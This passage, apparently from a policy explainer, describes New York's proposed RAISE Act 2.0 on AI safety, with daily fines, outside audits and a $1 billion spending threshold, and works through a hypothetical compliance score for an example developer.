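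New York legislators have since proposed a bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, that would require annual outside audits and charge the existing maximum fines for each day of a violation, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A repeat violation could then cost $90 million over 30 days. If the daily fines raised e to 0.55 and the audits scored 0.45, R would be about 0.64 against misuse and 0.67 against harm inside the developer. The bill would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, whatever its revenue. Company B, which spent $200 million, would still be exempt from the main duties.
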